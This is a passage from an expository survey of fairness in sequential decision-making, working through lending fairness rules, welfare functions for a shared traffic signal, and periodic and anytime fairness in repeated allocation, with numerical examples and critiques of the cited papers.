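| Group B, strict | 10% | 62% |
| Group B, middle | 30% | 88% |
| Group B, lax | 70% | 98% |

If the bank keeps A's cut-off, it has to approve 40 per cent of B's defaulters and 80 per cent of B's repayers. No single cut-off in B does this, but the bank can do it by tossing a coin to choose between the strict and the lax one. Applicants who pass the strict cut-off always get a loan, those who fail the lax one never do, and those in between have an even chance. The bank now rejects more repayers and approves more defaulters in B than it would with the middle cut-off, so its decisions are as inaccurate in B as in A.

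Equal opportunity only requires the last column to match. If the scores are fine enough, a single cut-off in B approves exactly 80 per cent of repayers, so the bank doesn't need a lottery.

Hardt and colleagues compared the rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for Asian, black, Hispanic and white borrowers. They counted a borrower as defaulting if he or she fell at least 90 days behind on any debt in the following 18 to 24 months. They assumed that lending is profitable when the chance of avoiding default is above 82 per cent.

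| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Best cut-off for each group, no fairness rule | 100% |
| Same cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Using the same cut-off for every group cost the bank almost nothing, but black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Equal opportunity cost less than a quarter as much as demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues also argue that equal opportunity gives the bank the right incentive, because the bank bears the cost of poor predictions and can reduce it by collecting better data. These figures don't measure how the loans affect borrowers afterwards.

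### How a fairness rule can lower a group's scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled those effects over one round of lending. The average change in a group's credit score is

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is their probability of getting a loan, and Δ(x) is the expected change in a borrower's score. People who don't get a loan keep their scores on average.

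For example, let the bank gain 1 from a repaid loan and lose 4 from a default, so that lending is profitable when the chance of repayment is above 80 per cent. Repaying adds 50 points to the borrower's score and defaulting takes off 100, so a loan raises the score on average when that chance is above two thirds. Group A consists of five equal bands, whose members repay with probability 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If the bank starts with the best band and works down, A's average score changes like this:

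| Share of A approved | Change in A's average score |
|---|---|
| 20% | +7 |
| 40% | +8 |
| 60% | +6 |
| 80% | −2 |
| 100% | −16 |

Liu and colleagues call this the outcome curve. The bank approves 20 per cent of A when it simply maximises profit. Any rate between 20 and 50 per cent is better for A's scores. Between 50 and 75 per cent the scores still rise, but by less than at 20 per cent, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At 75 per cent the scores stagnate, and above it they fall, which is active harm.

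Suppose group B's bands repay with probability 0.96, 0.94, 0.92, 0.9 and 0.6, so the bank would choose to approve 80 per cent of B. Under demographic parity it must settle on one rate for both groups, and the most profitable rate depends on how large A is:

| A's share of applicants | Approval rate under parity | Change in A's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Over 58% | 20% | +7 |
| 38% to 58% | 40% | +8 |
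| 20% to 38% | 60% | +6 |
| Under 20% | 80% | −2 |

The smaller A is, the less it costs the bank to make bad loans to A so it can keep lending to B. Liu and colleagues prove that if approving A at B's usual rate would lower A's scores, parity causes active harm whenever A is a small enough part of the population.

Equal opportunity is better for A in this example. If A makes up 18 per cent of applicants, the bank approves 60 per cent of A under equal opportunity, and A's average score rises by 6, whereas parity lowers it by 2. But Liu and colleagues found settings where parity does better, so neither rule is always better for the disadvantaged group. Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to A when the bank already approves a larger share of A's repayers than of B's. This can happen if nearly everyone in A is either very likely to repay or very likely to default.

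In this model, profit maximisation never causes active harm as long as every loan that is profitable for the bank also raises the borrower's expected score. I don't read this as a defence of unconstrained lending.

The result assumes that the bank judges everyone's scores correctly. If the bank underestimates group A's scores, it lends too little to that group, and a fairness rule helps in more cases. The basic model also assumes that a rejection does no harm, although someone who can't get a bank loan may have to borrow at a worse rate elsewhere.

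Liu and colleagues ran simulations on the same credit-score data under several assumptions about profits and score changes, and the results agreed with their theory. The simulations show that harm is possible with realistic score distributions, but they rely on assumed effects of loans on scores.

They suggest that a bank could instead maximise the improvement in A's scores, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example, that means approving 40 per cent of A if the bank can afford it. Each loan contributes its own expected change in score, so the total improvement is an ordinary expected return and the aim fits a constrained MDP without any ratios. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise treats long-term fairness as a requirement on people's later states. However, a bank that pursues this aim must be able to predict how a loan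 will affect a borrower.

### Parity over many loans

Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, extend the rules to repeated lending. They give applicants a separate reward from the bank's, equal to 1 for every loan offered. Demographic parity then requires the same average discounted reward for people who start in each group. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison among people who are creditworthy at the start. This avoids the problem with ratios because the denominators are fixed at the start and the bank's policy can't change them. However, this version of equal opportunity doesn't protect someone who becomes creditworthy later.

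If nobody changes group, the best fair policy is the solution of a linear program. It is the clinic's program with one more condition for each group z:

(1/p_z) Σ ν(s,a) g(s,a) = c

Here g is the applicants' reward, the sum is over the states of group z, p_z is the group's share of the population, and c is a variable that the program solves for. Because p_z is constant, there is no need to search over values of c.

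Wen and colleagues also show that a fair policy may have to randomise. In their example, the majority receives a reward of 1 at every step after the first, whatever the decision-maker does. For the minority, one initial decision gives a reward of 2 at every later step and the other gives no reward. With a discount factor of ½, the majority's discounted average reward is ½ and the minority's is either 1 or 0, so the only fair policy is to choose between the two decisions with equal probability. If neither decision gave the minority any reward, no policy would be fair. A lender always has a fair policy available, because it can offer loans to everyone with the same probability.

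The same program can handle a causal version of fairness, which compares minority applicants with imagined majority applicants who have the incomes they would have had as members of the minority. This changes only the starting distribution, so the constraint remains linear. Hu and Zhang's *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2022) also constrains particular causal paths. It models a policy as a "soft intervention", which replaces the equation that determines a variable with a new rule instead of fixing the variable at one value.

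For problems too large for a linear program, Wen and colleagues use a search method that samples many policies and ranks them by how close they come to parity. Once enough of them are within the permitted gap, it ranks those by the bank's reward and draws the next sample from policies similar to the best. The search may stop at a policy that is only locally optimal.

This method was tested on a simulated bank over 50 steps. The state is the bank's current estimate of the applicant's chance of repaying. A repayment raises the estimate, a default lowers it, and a rejection lowers it slightly, to represent the harm of having to borrow elsewhere. The permitted gap between the groups was 0.1. For comparison, an "optimistic" lender assumed that its decisions don't affect later scores, and a "conservative" one offered loans at the same rate whatever the applicant's score.

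| Lender | Reward, parity | Gap, parity | Reward, equal opportunity | Gap, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race-blind, no fairness rule | 10.43 | 0.42 | 10.43 | 0.37 |
| Optimistic | 10.41 | 0.14 | 10.43 | 0.11 |
| Wen and colleagues' method | 10.40 | 0.10 | 10.43 | 0.10 |
| Conservative | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 |

Wen and colleagues conclude that a lender must account for the effects of its decisions. The table supports this only weakly, since the optimistic lender removed most of the gap and missed the target under equal opportunity by just 0.01. The clearer result is that parity reduced the bank's reward by only about 0.3 per cent, whereas it reduced profit by 30 per cent in Hardt and colleagues' data. The reduction was probably smaller partly because Wen and colleagues permitted a gap and set the interest rate so that the average applicant was profitable. They also chose several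 parameters by hand, including the harm of a rejection.

The conservative policy is useful when the bank doesn't yet know how loans affect scores. It satisfies parity whatever those effects are, so the bank can follow it while collecting data and then switch to a better policy.

### Whether a tuned penalty does as well

A designer may be able to replace a fairness constraint with a well-tuned penalty and get nearly the same policy, but this depends partly on what she penalises. A fixed bonus for each loan to group A is a Markov reward, but a penalty on the gap between the two groups' approval rates isn't, because the gap depends on the whole policy.

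Liu and colleagues analysed penalties on the gap between groups. With no penalty, the bank maximises profit, and as the penalty grows, its policy approaches the one that satisfies the constraint exactly. The penalty can also harm group A in much the same ways as the constraint. In one round of lending, then, a penalty is a good substitute for a constraint.

A fixed bonus can work too. In the five-band example where A makes up 18 per cent of applicants, any bonus between 2 and 3 for a loan to A makes it optimal to approve exactly 80 per cent of A, the same rate as in B. The bank needs no lottery because the target falls on the boundary between two bands. If scores are finely divided, the bank can choose a bonus that comes close to any target, just as the clinic with a hundred departments could nearly meet its quota. For equal opportunity, the bank can apply the bonus only to repaid loans.

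Equalised odds is different. Bonuses for repaid loans and charges for defaults always lead to a single cut-off in group B, unless they make every loan there worth exactly zero, in which case every policy for B is optimal. Neither singles out the mixture of a strict and a lax cut-off. (With fine enough scores, the bank could reach the same rates without a lottery by approving some people with lower scores than others it rejects, but it would struggle to justify that to the people it rejected.)

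A fixed bonus also goes out of date when scores change. Suppose defaults push half of A's fourth band into the fifth by the following year. With the old bonus, the bank now approves 70 per cent of A but still 80 per cent of B. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) describes earlier work which found that the usual penalty terms for long-term fairness may fail when predictions change the population. The designer could adjust the bonus by hand every year, but a constrained learner makes the same adjustment automatically when it updates its multiplier.

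Constrained methods have their own difficulties. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) notes that most fairness definitions can be written as constraints, but some of these are constraints on ratios, which the standard algorithms don't handle. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) seeks equal long-term outcomes by improving one group's policy at a time while holding the others fixed, and acknowledges that this may miss the optimum. Suppose the five-band bank starts by approving 20 per cent of each group and permits a gap of ten points. It raises B's rate to 30 per cent and then stops, because more loans to A would lose money and more loans to B would break the rule. Approving 70 per cent of A and 80 per cent of B would be more profitable, but the bank would have to change both rates together to get there.

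Experiments give the objection some support. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a bank that sees repayment outcomes only for the people it lends to. Its method, SELLF, relies on tuned regularisation weights. In a simulation with ten credit scores, SELLF was as fair as a baseline given information the bank would normally lack, and it earned a higher reward. The paper also reports similar rewards for PPO, a standard algorithm that only maximises reward; two fairness methods, POCAR and ELBERT; and FOCOPS, a general-purpose algorithm for constrained problems. This doesn't show that the four are equally fair, since PPO ignores fairness. Wen and colleagues' simulation doesn't settle the matter either, because none of its lenders used a penalty.

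Under equal opportunity, penalties and constraints both require the bank to know how many of the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If it underestimates that number in group A, it will overestimate the approval rate among A's applicants who would repay, and it may appear to meet its target while still rejecting too many of them.

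## A service shared by several users

The bank's fairness rules compare how often it approves people from each group. A designer whose program serves everybody at once can instead measure how well each user does and combine the results into one score, using a rule economists call a welfare function. Suppose an engineer has to choose one of four timing plans for a traffic signal where a main road meets a side street and a lane. Each road's return is the average number of its cars that get through per minute.

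The simplest welfare function is the sum of the returns. Another is the minimum, which counts only the worst-off road, and an engineer who maximises it follows the maximin rule. Nash welfare, which comes from John Nash's work on bargaining, is the product of the returns. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, use the generalized Gini function, which sorts the returns from smallest to largest and gives the smaller ones more weight:

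W(v) = w₁v₍₁₎ + w₂v₍₂₎ + … + wₙv₍ₙ₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0

Here v₍₁₎ is the smallest return, v₍₂₎ the next smallest, and so on, and the weights add up to 1. With weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, the plans score as follows:

| Plan | Main road | Side street | Lane | Sum | Minimum | Gini | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 5.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 3 | 26 | 3 | 6.1 | 360 |
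| 3 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 22 | 5 | 6.3 | 350 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 6.0 | 216 |

Each function ranks a different plan first. The sum is highest for plan 1, which never gives the lane a green light, and the minimum is highest for plan 4, which lets through the fewest cars. The Gini function lies between these two, approaching the average return as its weights become equal and the minimum as w₁ approaches 1.

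### The argument for the product

*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) proposes four axioms for choosing between such functions. Pareto optimality requires a policy to score higher than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Anonymity requires the score to stay the same when users swap places. Continuity requires that if one policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two has the same score as the first. Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality requires the comparison between two policies to depend only on the ratio of each user's returns under them.

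They prove that if every state offers at least four actions, only Nash welfare (or an increasing function of it) satisfies all four axioms. The minimum violates Pareto optimality, since it gives returns of 6, 6 and 6 the same score as returns of 12, 9 and 6. Both the minimum and the Gini function violate the axiom about ratios.

That axiom makes the units irrelevant. Suppose every vehicle in the lane is a minibus carrying four people, and the engineer counts people there instead of vehicles. The lane's returns become 0, 12, 20 and 24. The sum now picks plan 3, and the minimum and the Gini function pick plan 2. The product still picks plan 2, because multiplying one column by four multiplies every product by four.

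This is an advantage when the returns have no common unit, as with a car's speed and its passengers' comfort, but a drawback at a crossing, where engineers can compare the roads directly. If the lane really carries four times as many people, most engineers would want that to count. So the uniqueness result is a good argument for the product only where nobody can say how much one user's gain matters compared with another's.

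The product also works only when returns are positive. Traffic engineers often use waiting time as a negative reward. With two roads, the product is then higher for returns of −10 and −10 than for returns of −2 and −3. Adding a large enough constant makes the returns positive, but the ranking can change with the constant.

Mandal and Gan also compare the best policy under Nash welfare with the best under maximin. With n users, the Nash policy gives each of them at least 1/n of what they would get under maximin, and no better guarantee is possible. A user in a large group may therefore lose nearly everything that maximin would have given them.

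### Only a weighted sum fits into one reward

The signal's designer could avoid new algorithms if one reward ranked policies in the same way as her welfare function. Skalse and Abate determine when this is possible. Suppose a ranking of policies depends only on several expected returns, J₁ to Jₖ, which come from rewards R₁ to Rₖ. Their Theorem 1 states that if any Markov reward on the same states and actions expresses the ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does:

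R(s,a) = w₁R₁(s,a) + … + wₖRₖ(s,a)

The theorem is related to Harsanyi's, which led to the same weighted sum in the kidney case. The proof uses the fact that every expected return is linear in the occupancy measure. Suppose some reward R expresses the ranking. Take a policy that uses every action with some probability, so that its occupancy measure can shift slightly in any direction the transitions allow. If a shift leaves J₁ to Jₖ unchanged, the old and new policies rank equally, so their expected returns under R are also equal. A linear function that stays constant whenever several others do must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

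For maximin, consider a simpler crossing of two equal roads, where the northern road gets a share x of the green time. The roads' returns are proportional to x and 1 − x. As x grows, a weighted sum of these returns rises steadily, falls steadily or stays the same, but their minimum rises until x is ½ and then falls. So no Markov reward on these states and actions can rank policies by the minimum.

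Skalse and Abate's corollary for maximin has one exception, when the same user has the lowest return under every policy. For example, a cycle lane might get a green light only when the road beside it does, and let fewer people through. The signal can then maximise the cycle lane's return alone.

The corollary seems to miss another exception. Suppose two lanes always get a green light together. The first lets 10 cars a minute through on green and none on red. The second lets 7 through on green and 3 on red, because its drivers may turn on red. If x is now the share of time the light is green, the returns are 10x and 3 + 4x. The first lane is worse off when x is below ½ and the second when x is above ½, but more green time raises both returns, so a reward for green time ranks policies exactly as the minimum return does.

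The Gini function is an ordinary weighted sum if the users keep the same order from worst-off to best-off under every policy, because each user then always gets the same weight.

An engineer might rank policies by how many roads reach a required flow. No Markov reward expresses this ranking if at least one road reaches its required flow under some policies and misses it under others. This is because expected return changes gradually as the engineer mixes one policy into another, while the number of roads that reach their required flow changes only in whole numbers.

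She might instead raise one road's return to a threshold before maximising another road's, which resembles the clinic's quota. A reward can express this in only three cases: every policy reaches the threshold, no policy reaches it, or the two roads' rewards rank all policies alike.

### Weights that respond to the results

Theorem 1 is about ranking every policy, but a designer may only want the best one. For a concave welfare function, meaning one whose graph never bends upwards, some weighted sum makes the fair policy optimal, though it may make other policies optimal too.

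*FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two actions, which we can treat as two phases of a traffic signal. The first phase lets through 1 car from the north and 4 from the east. The second lets through 3 from the north and 1 from the east. If the first phase gets a share p of the cycles, the average returns are 3 − 2p for the north and 1 + 3p for the east. Their product is largest when p is 7/12, which gives returns of about 1.83 and 2.75.

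The only weights that make this policy optimal, apart from scaling, are one divided by each return, which gives 6/11 for the north and 4/11 for the east. With these weights, the first phase is worth 6/11 + 16/11 = 2 and the second is worth 18/11 + 4/11 = 2. As with the clinic's bonus, every policy is then optimal, and a slight change in either weight makes the signal use one phase forever.

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of this. A delivery company finds that its program neglects some locations. Its engineers raise the weights on deliveries there, and the program starts to neglect other locations instead.

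The designer can solve the problem by letting the weights change. Suppose the signal sets each road's weight to one divided by the number of cars from that road that have got through so far, then chooses the phase with the higher weighted reward. If it starts with the first phase, the sequence over 12 cycles is 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1. It uses the first phase seven times and the second five times, which is exactly the optimal share.

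The same idea works for any concave function of the expected returns. A smooth concave curve never rises above its tangents, so its height at each point is the lowest value of any tangent there. Each tangent is a weighted sum of the returns plus a constant. Maximising welfare therefore becomes a game between two players. One chooses the tangent that gives the current policy its lowest score, and the other chooses the best policy for that tangent. The second player solves an ordinary MDP in each round. For the Gini function, the first player gives the largest weight to whoever is worst off.

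The game also applies to the wider class of problems called convex MDPs, in which the goal is to minimise a convex function of the occupancy measure or, equivalently, to maximise a concave one. This is a substantial reply to the impossibility results, because a standard learner can solve such a problem through a sequence of rewards even when no fixed reward would work. But as with the clinic's multiplier, the optimum is approached by the average of the policies, and the signal's policy in any single cycle still uses only one phase.

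Mandal and Gan apply this method to maximin. At the start of each episode, one algorithm sets the weights of the users' rewards, and another chooses a policy for the resulting single reward. They measure performance by regret, the total shortfall in welfare compared with always using the best policy. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, regret grows at most in proportion to HS√(AT), apart from logarithmic factors. However, this version of regret adds up each user's returns over all episodes before taking the minimum, so the signal could favour one road on Monday and the other on Tuesday without adding to its regret.

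For regret that counts each episode separately, the paper uses a different algorithm, which plans with the most favourable model consistent with the data. Its regret bound is H²S√(AT) for the minimum and the Gini function, and nHⁿ⁺¹S√(AT) for Nash welfare. The paper also proves that some exponential growth in n is unavoidable for Nash welfare. But Nash welfare is the product of n returns, so it can itself be as large as Hⁿ. If we divide each bound by the largest possible value of its welfare function, the bound for Nash welfare is only n times the bound for the minimum.

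### Fair on average or fair in every run

So far, the welfare function has applied to expected returns, meaning each road's return averaged over all possible runs. The alternative is to compute the welfare of each run and then average over the runs, which gives the expected welfare.

Suppose a signal has one unit of green time to give in each of two rounds, and compare two schemes:

| Scheme | Totals for north and east | Expected totals | Minimum of the expected totals | Expected minimum |
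|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin in each round | (2, 0) or (0, 2) with probability ¼ each, otherwise (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Strict alternation | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The first measure, the welfare of the expected returns, is about ex ante fairness, so it gives the schemes the same value. The second, expected welfare, is about ex post fairness, and it falls by half under the coins because half the time one road gets nothing. Fan and colleagues prefer expected welfare because under the first measure a policy can count as fair even when it is unfair in every run. By Jensen's inequality, expected welfare is never higher than the welfare of the expected returns when the welfare function is concave.

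The gap matters most in short runs. Over 100 rounds of fair coins, each road's expected total is 50 units, and the expected minimum is about 46. But an average over 100 rounds means little to drivers who use the crossing only once or twice.

The two objectives also need different policies. Siddique and colleagues prove that a stationary policy is always enough to maximise the Gini function of the expected returns, though it may have to randomise. As with the tanker's rota, a stationary policy can match the occupancy measure of any policy that uses memory, so it is also enough for the minimum and the product of the expected returns. Maximising the expected minimum, however, may require a policy that takes past rewards into account. Skalse and Abate suggest this about maximin, as an intuition for their result, but the objective they define is the minimum of the expected returns, which doesn't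 require memory.

Memory can greatly affect expected welfare. If the signal has no record of the first round and gives each unit to the north with probability p, the expected minimum is 2p(1 − p), which is at most ½. To alternate, the signal needs a record of which road it served first.

An example from Fan and colleagues, adapted here to traffic, shows that the loss can grow with the number of users. Suppose an ambulance arrives on one of ten roads, chosen at random, and that road gets one unit of green time. The signal can then give one unit each to any nine of the ten roads. Without a record of which road the ambulance used, the signal leaves out that road only one time in ten. Otherwise, some road gets no green time and the product is zero. With a record, the signal can always leave out the ambulance's road, so every road gets one unit.

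The record also lets a reward express the requirement. In the two-round example, the state can include the road served first, and the reward can be 1 for serving the other road in the second round. The expected return then equals the expected minimum under every policy. Expected welfare therefore failed to fit a Markov reward only because the state left out the past. Adding memory doesn't let a reward express the minimum of the expected returns, because that minimum, like the preference for tossing a coin for the kidney, isn't linear in the probabilities of different runs.

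The welfare of expected returns also shares an awkward feature with the clinic's quota, which is that the best policy can depend on where one starts. Suppose four cars get through from the north before the signal makes any choice, and it can then let through ten more from the two roads together. Judged from the beginning, the best division under maximin is three more from the north and seven from the east, which gives both roads seven. A signal that started afresh after the first four cars would let through five from each. Siddique and colleagues point out that dynamic programming, which solves the later steps of a problem before the earlier ones, therefore doesn't work directly. (They also show that the difficulty disappears for long-run average rewards in environments where the starting point has no lasting effect.)

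### Why expected Nash welfare is hard to maximise

Nash welfare here means the geometric mean of the users' returns. An efficient algorithm can find the policy that maximizes the Nash welfare of expected returns, but maximizing expected Nash welfare is much harder. Fan and colleagues prove that, for some constant factor, no efficient algorithm can always find a policy within that factor of the best, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

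Their proof starts from the problem of dividing indivisible goods. Each good becomes a state, and the action is the choice of who gets it. If two people agree on what each good is worth, the product is largest when their shares are as close to equal in value as possible, and finding such a division is a well-known hard problem. If only expected returns mattered, tossing a coin for each good would give each person exactly half the total value on average.

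Fan and colleagues therefore offer an algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, that isn't guaranteed to find the best policy. For each state and action, it stores an estimated return for each user, instead of the single estimate stored in ordinary Q-learning. It also keeps a running total of what each user has received, and chooses the action that maximises the welfare of past and expected future rewards together, so a user who has received little so far gets priority.

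They claim to prove that the stored estimates converge, but one step looks doubtful. It requires that a small change in the estimates lead to an even smaller change after an update. Suppose two actions in the next state have estimated returns of (1, 4) and (4, 1). Both products are 4, so a tiny change in either pair can switch which action is chosen, and this changes each user's estimate by almost 3 before discounting. The estimates may still converge in practice, as they appeared to in the experiments.

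### Otters, taxis and data centres

Siddique and colleagues adapted three standard deep-learning algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) to the Gini function and tested them in simulations. The first modeled two endangered species, sea otters and the northern abalone they eat. In each step the program could introduce otters, control their numbers, act against poachers, divide its effort between the last two, or do nothing. The second modeled a traffic signal at a crossing with four directions and eight lanes, and the third modeled a network that divided bandwidth among 16 computers.

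In all three, the adapted algorithms had higher Gini scores than the originals, as expected, since they had learned to maximise those scores. The users' results also varied less by a separate measure of inequality. The original algorithms achieved a higher total density of otters and abalone, but with a much larger gap between the two. At the crossing, the adapted algorithms made drivers wait somewhat longer on average, which Siddique and colleagues consider a limited sacrifice for fairness.

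Fan and colleagues tested Welfare Q-Learning on a simulated taxi that served several routes. Welfare Q-Learning achieved the highest Nash welfare of the methods compared. The best fixed weights achieved the lowest, because no choice of weights led the taxi to serve every route. A simple scheme that switched to the next route every 227 steps did nearly as well as Welfare Q-Learning. It did clearly worse in a second simulation, where the agent gathered gold, gems and swords that appeared and disappeared at random.

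In that second simulation, the program with fixed weights neglected swords. With the value of a sword raised to 50, it gathered swords and ignored gems. The program that maximised Nash welfare collected a similar mix in both cases, as expected from the axiom about ratios. It learned more slowly as the number of users grew, since it had more estimates to store.

Kim and colleagues' method, FairDICE, learns from a fixed set of past data, which would suit a city that doesn't want to experiment on its drivers. It maximises the welfare of expected returns, learning one weight for each user, and subtracts a penalty when the new policy's occupancy measure departs from the data. In their two-action example, if the first action makes up 70 per cent of the data, the penalty raises that action's best share from 58 to 66 per cent.

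The penalty also makes the right fixed weights lead to only one policy, much as the entropy bonus did for the clinic. The designer could therefore search for these weights by hand, but FairDICE finds them during training.

In one test, an agent could walk to any of three goals, each of which rewarded a different user. The data came from 300 random walks. Jain's index measures equality and is 1 when all users get the same:

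| Policy | Total return | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.024 | 0.710 |
| FairDICE, maximising the sum | 0.086 | 0.500 |
| FairDICE, maximising Nash welfare | 0.082 | 0.996 |

Almost complete equality reduced the total by about 5 per cent. On a set of simulated robots, FairDICE matched or exceeded the Nash welfare of methods that tried many fixed weights. The "users" in this test were goals such as speed and energy efficiency, so the result is evidence about the optimisation but little evidence about fairness between people. FairDICE also requires a concave welfare function, so it can't use one that counts how many users reach a threshold.

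A more recent paper, *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026), covers users who each control part of the service. It gives each user a score equal to the logarithm of their own expected return plus α times the sum of the logarithms of the others' expected returns. When α is 1, all the users maximise Nash welfare.

Suppose two neighbouring districts each run their own signal, and each can either cooperate or send its queues to the other. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. Mutual cooperation is stable once α reaches ln(4/3)/ln 3, or about 0.26, so neither district has to give the other's payoff as much weight as its own. But at that level it is also stable for neither to cooperate, and the districts could easily get stuck there.

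### Whether a single number is enough

These results bear on the dispute over whether reward is enough for intelligence. Replying to Silver and colleagues, Vamplew and colleagues argued that agents with several separate rewards can capture important aspects of intelligence that agents with a single reward can't. They also considered which kind of agent would be a more feasible and safer basis for general intelligence. Skalse and Abate describe Vamplew and colleagues' case as resting on qualitative arguments and biological evidence. They present Theorem 1 as a mathematical result on the narrower question of which incentives each kind of reward can express.

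Theorem 1 supports Vamplew and colleagues on that narrower question, but it doesn't refute Silver and colleagues. The theorem limits what a designer can ask for with one Markov reward, but an agent can still become very capable while pursuing the wrong goal. For example, a traffic signal that maximises total flow could become extremely skilled at predicting traffic while keeping the lane on red.

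A defender of scalar reward can also point out that "scalar" and "Markov" are different restrictions. The designer could compute the welfare of each day's returns and give the signal that number as its reward at midnight. This reward is scalar and expresses expected welfare exactly. It isn't Markov unless the state records what each road has received, but that is a reason to add the record to the state, not to use several rewards. If the goal is the welfare of expected returns, she can use weights that change, and the signal still receives only one number at a time.

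Both answers are correct, but calculating the midnight payment or the new weights requires keeping the roads' returns separate. Learning is also harder for a traffic signal that receives only the final number, because one low score after thousands of decisions doesn't identify the road it neglected. For a related reason, Fan and colleagues' program stores a separate estimate for each user, since a single estimate of welfare isn't enough to determine whom to serve next.

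## Handing out goods over many rounds

The traffic signal could alternate once its state recorded which road it had served first. Most allocations run for more than two rounds, so there is more to record. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to ship 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries. The first plan sends 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months, then does the same for country B. The second sends 10,000 a month to each country for four months. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses, but the first leaves B without vaccine for the first two months.

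A shipment to A in the third month helps even out the totals if A has received less so far, and makes them more unequal if A has received more. The state has to include whether A is behind or ahead, and the designer has to decide how often to compare the totals.

### When to check

Alamdari and colleagues use a simpler example for their definitions. A program hands out doughnuts one at a time to three children, A, B and C. Let τₜ be the history of the first t rounds and T the last round. A status function U turns a history into a list with one number per child, here the number of doughnuts that child has received so far. A function W scores one such list, and a function Wₑₓ scores a sequence of lists.

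- Long-term fairness is W(U(τ_T)), so only the final totals matter.
- Periodic fairness with period p is Wₑₓ(U(τₚ), U(τ₂ₚ), U(τ₃ₚ), …).
- Anytime fairness is periodic fairness with a period of 1.
- Bounded fairness applies Wₑₓ to the rounds that a filter picks out. The filter can depend on events, such as a box becoming empty.

These definitions produce scores. They can be turned into a pass-or-fail test if a check succeeds when no child is more than one doughnut ahead of another, and an allocation passes when every check succeeds. The table shows five ways to hand out a dozen doughnuts from two boxes, the first holding nine and the second three. The periodic check comes after every six doughnuts, and the bounded check comes each time a box runs out.

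| Order | Long-term | Periodic | Bounded | Anytime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCABCABCAAA | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| AAAABBBBCCCC | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| AABBCCAABBCC | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| AAABBBCCCABC | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| ABCABCABCABC | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Economists and computer scientists who study fair division have a similar anytime rule. *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Scheduling* (2026) defines an allocation as temporally envy-free up to one good if, after every round, removing a single item from the envied person's share would eliminate any envy. For identical doughnuts, this is the test in the last column. But *Minimizing Cumulative Envy in Allocating a Sequence of Items* (2026) explains that the temporal model assumes complete information about which goods will arrive and what each is worth to everyone. A program that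 learns by trial and error usually starts with neither piece of information.

### How much the program has to remember

After ten rounds with three children, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible histories but only 66 possible lists of totals. This is because there are 66 ways to divide ten identical doughnuts among three children. If fairness depends only on totals, the program can treat all histories with the same totals alike.

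The total each child receives is not always enough to judge whether goods were shared fairly. Suppose two children, A and B, receive four doughnuts in the order ABAB or ABBA. Each child gets two either way, but in ABAB, A is ahead twice and B never is, while in ABBA each is ahead once. Alamdari and colleagues suggest a score that detects this difference. After each round, it measures how far each child's total is above or below the average. It adds up these differences for each child, squares each child's sum, and subtracts the squares as a penalty. ABBA scores 0 and ABAB scores −2. To use this score, the program must store each child's running sum of differences as well as their doughnut total.

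Rules about waiting need a different record. In a preliminary 2023 version of the paper, Alamdari and colleagues mention a research group where every student must get to present at least once in any three-month period. Here the program must track how long ago each student last presented, and the total number of presentations doesn't help. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise summarises each participant's history by the gaps between wins.

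Other rules can be checked with less information than the totals. Under the anytime rule, as long as nobody has ever been two doughnuts ahead, there are only seven possible situations: the children are level, one of the three is ahead, or two are ahead of the third. An eighth state can record that the program has broken the rule. These eight states are enough for any number of rounds, whereas after 10,000 rounds there are about 50 million possible lists of totals.

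The program needs little memory because the rule doesn't let it make up for a gap of two or more. If it could, it would have to store the size of the gap, which can keep growing for as long as the program runs. The 2023 version uses this to prove that some fairness objectives can't be Markov in any finite environment. The difference between two children's totals can be any whole number, but a function of finitely many states and actions takes only finitely many values.

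The 2024 paper proves that a finite memory can make the status function Markov exactly when the function takes finitely many values and a regular expression can describe the histories that lead to each value. Alamdari and colleagues add that many policies run for a short enough time to store the totals anyway.

### A reward machine for taking turns

A reward machine, introduced earlier as a small machine that runs alongside the environment, is a compact way to write a reward of this kind. The designer lists the machine's states, specifies how each event changes the state, and attaches a reward to each change. For the anytime rule the changes are:

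| Who is ahead | A gets the next one | B gets the next one | C gets the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
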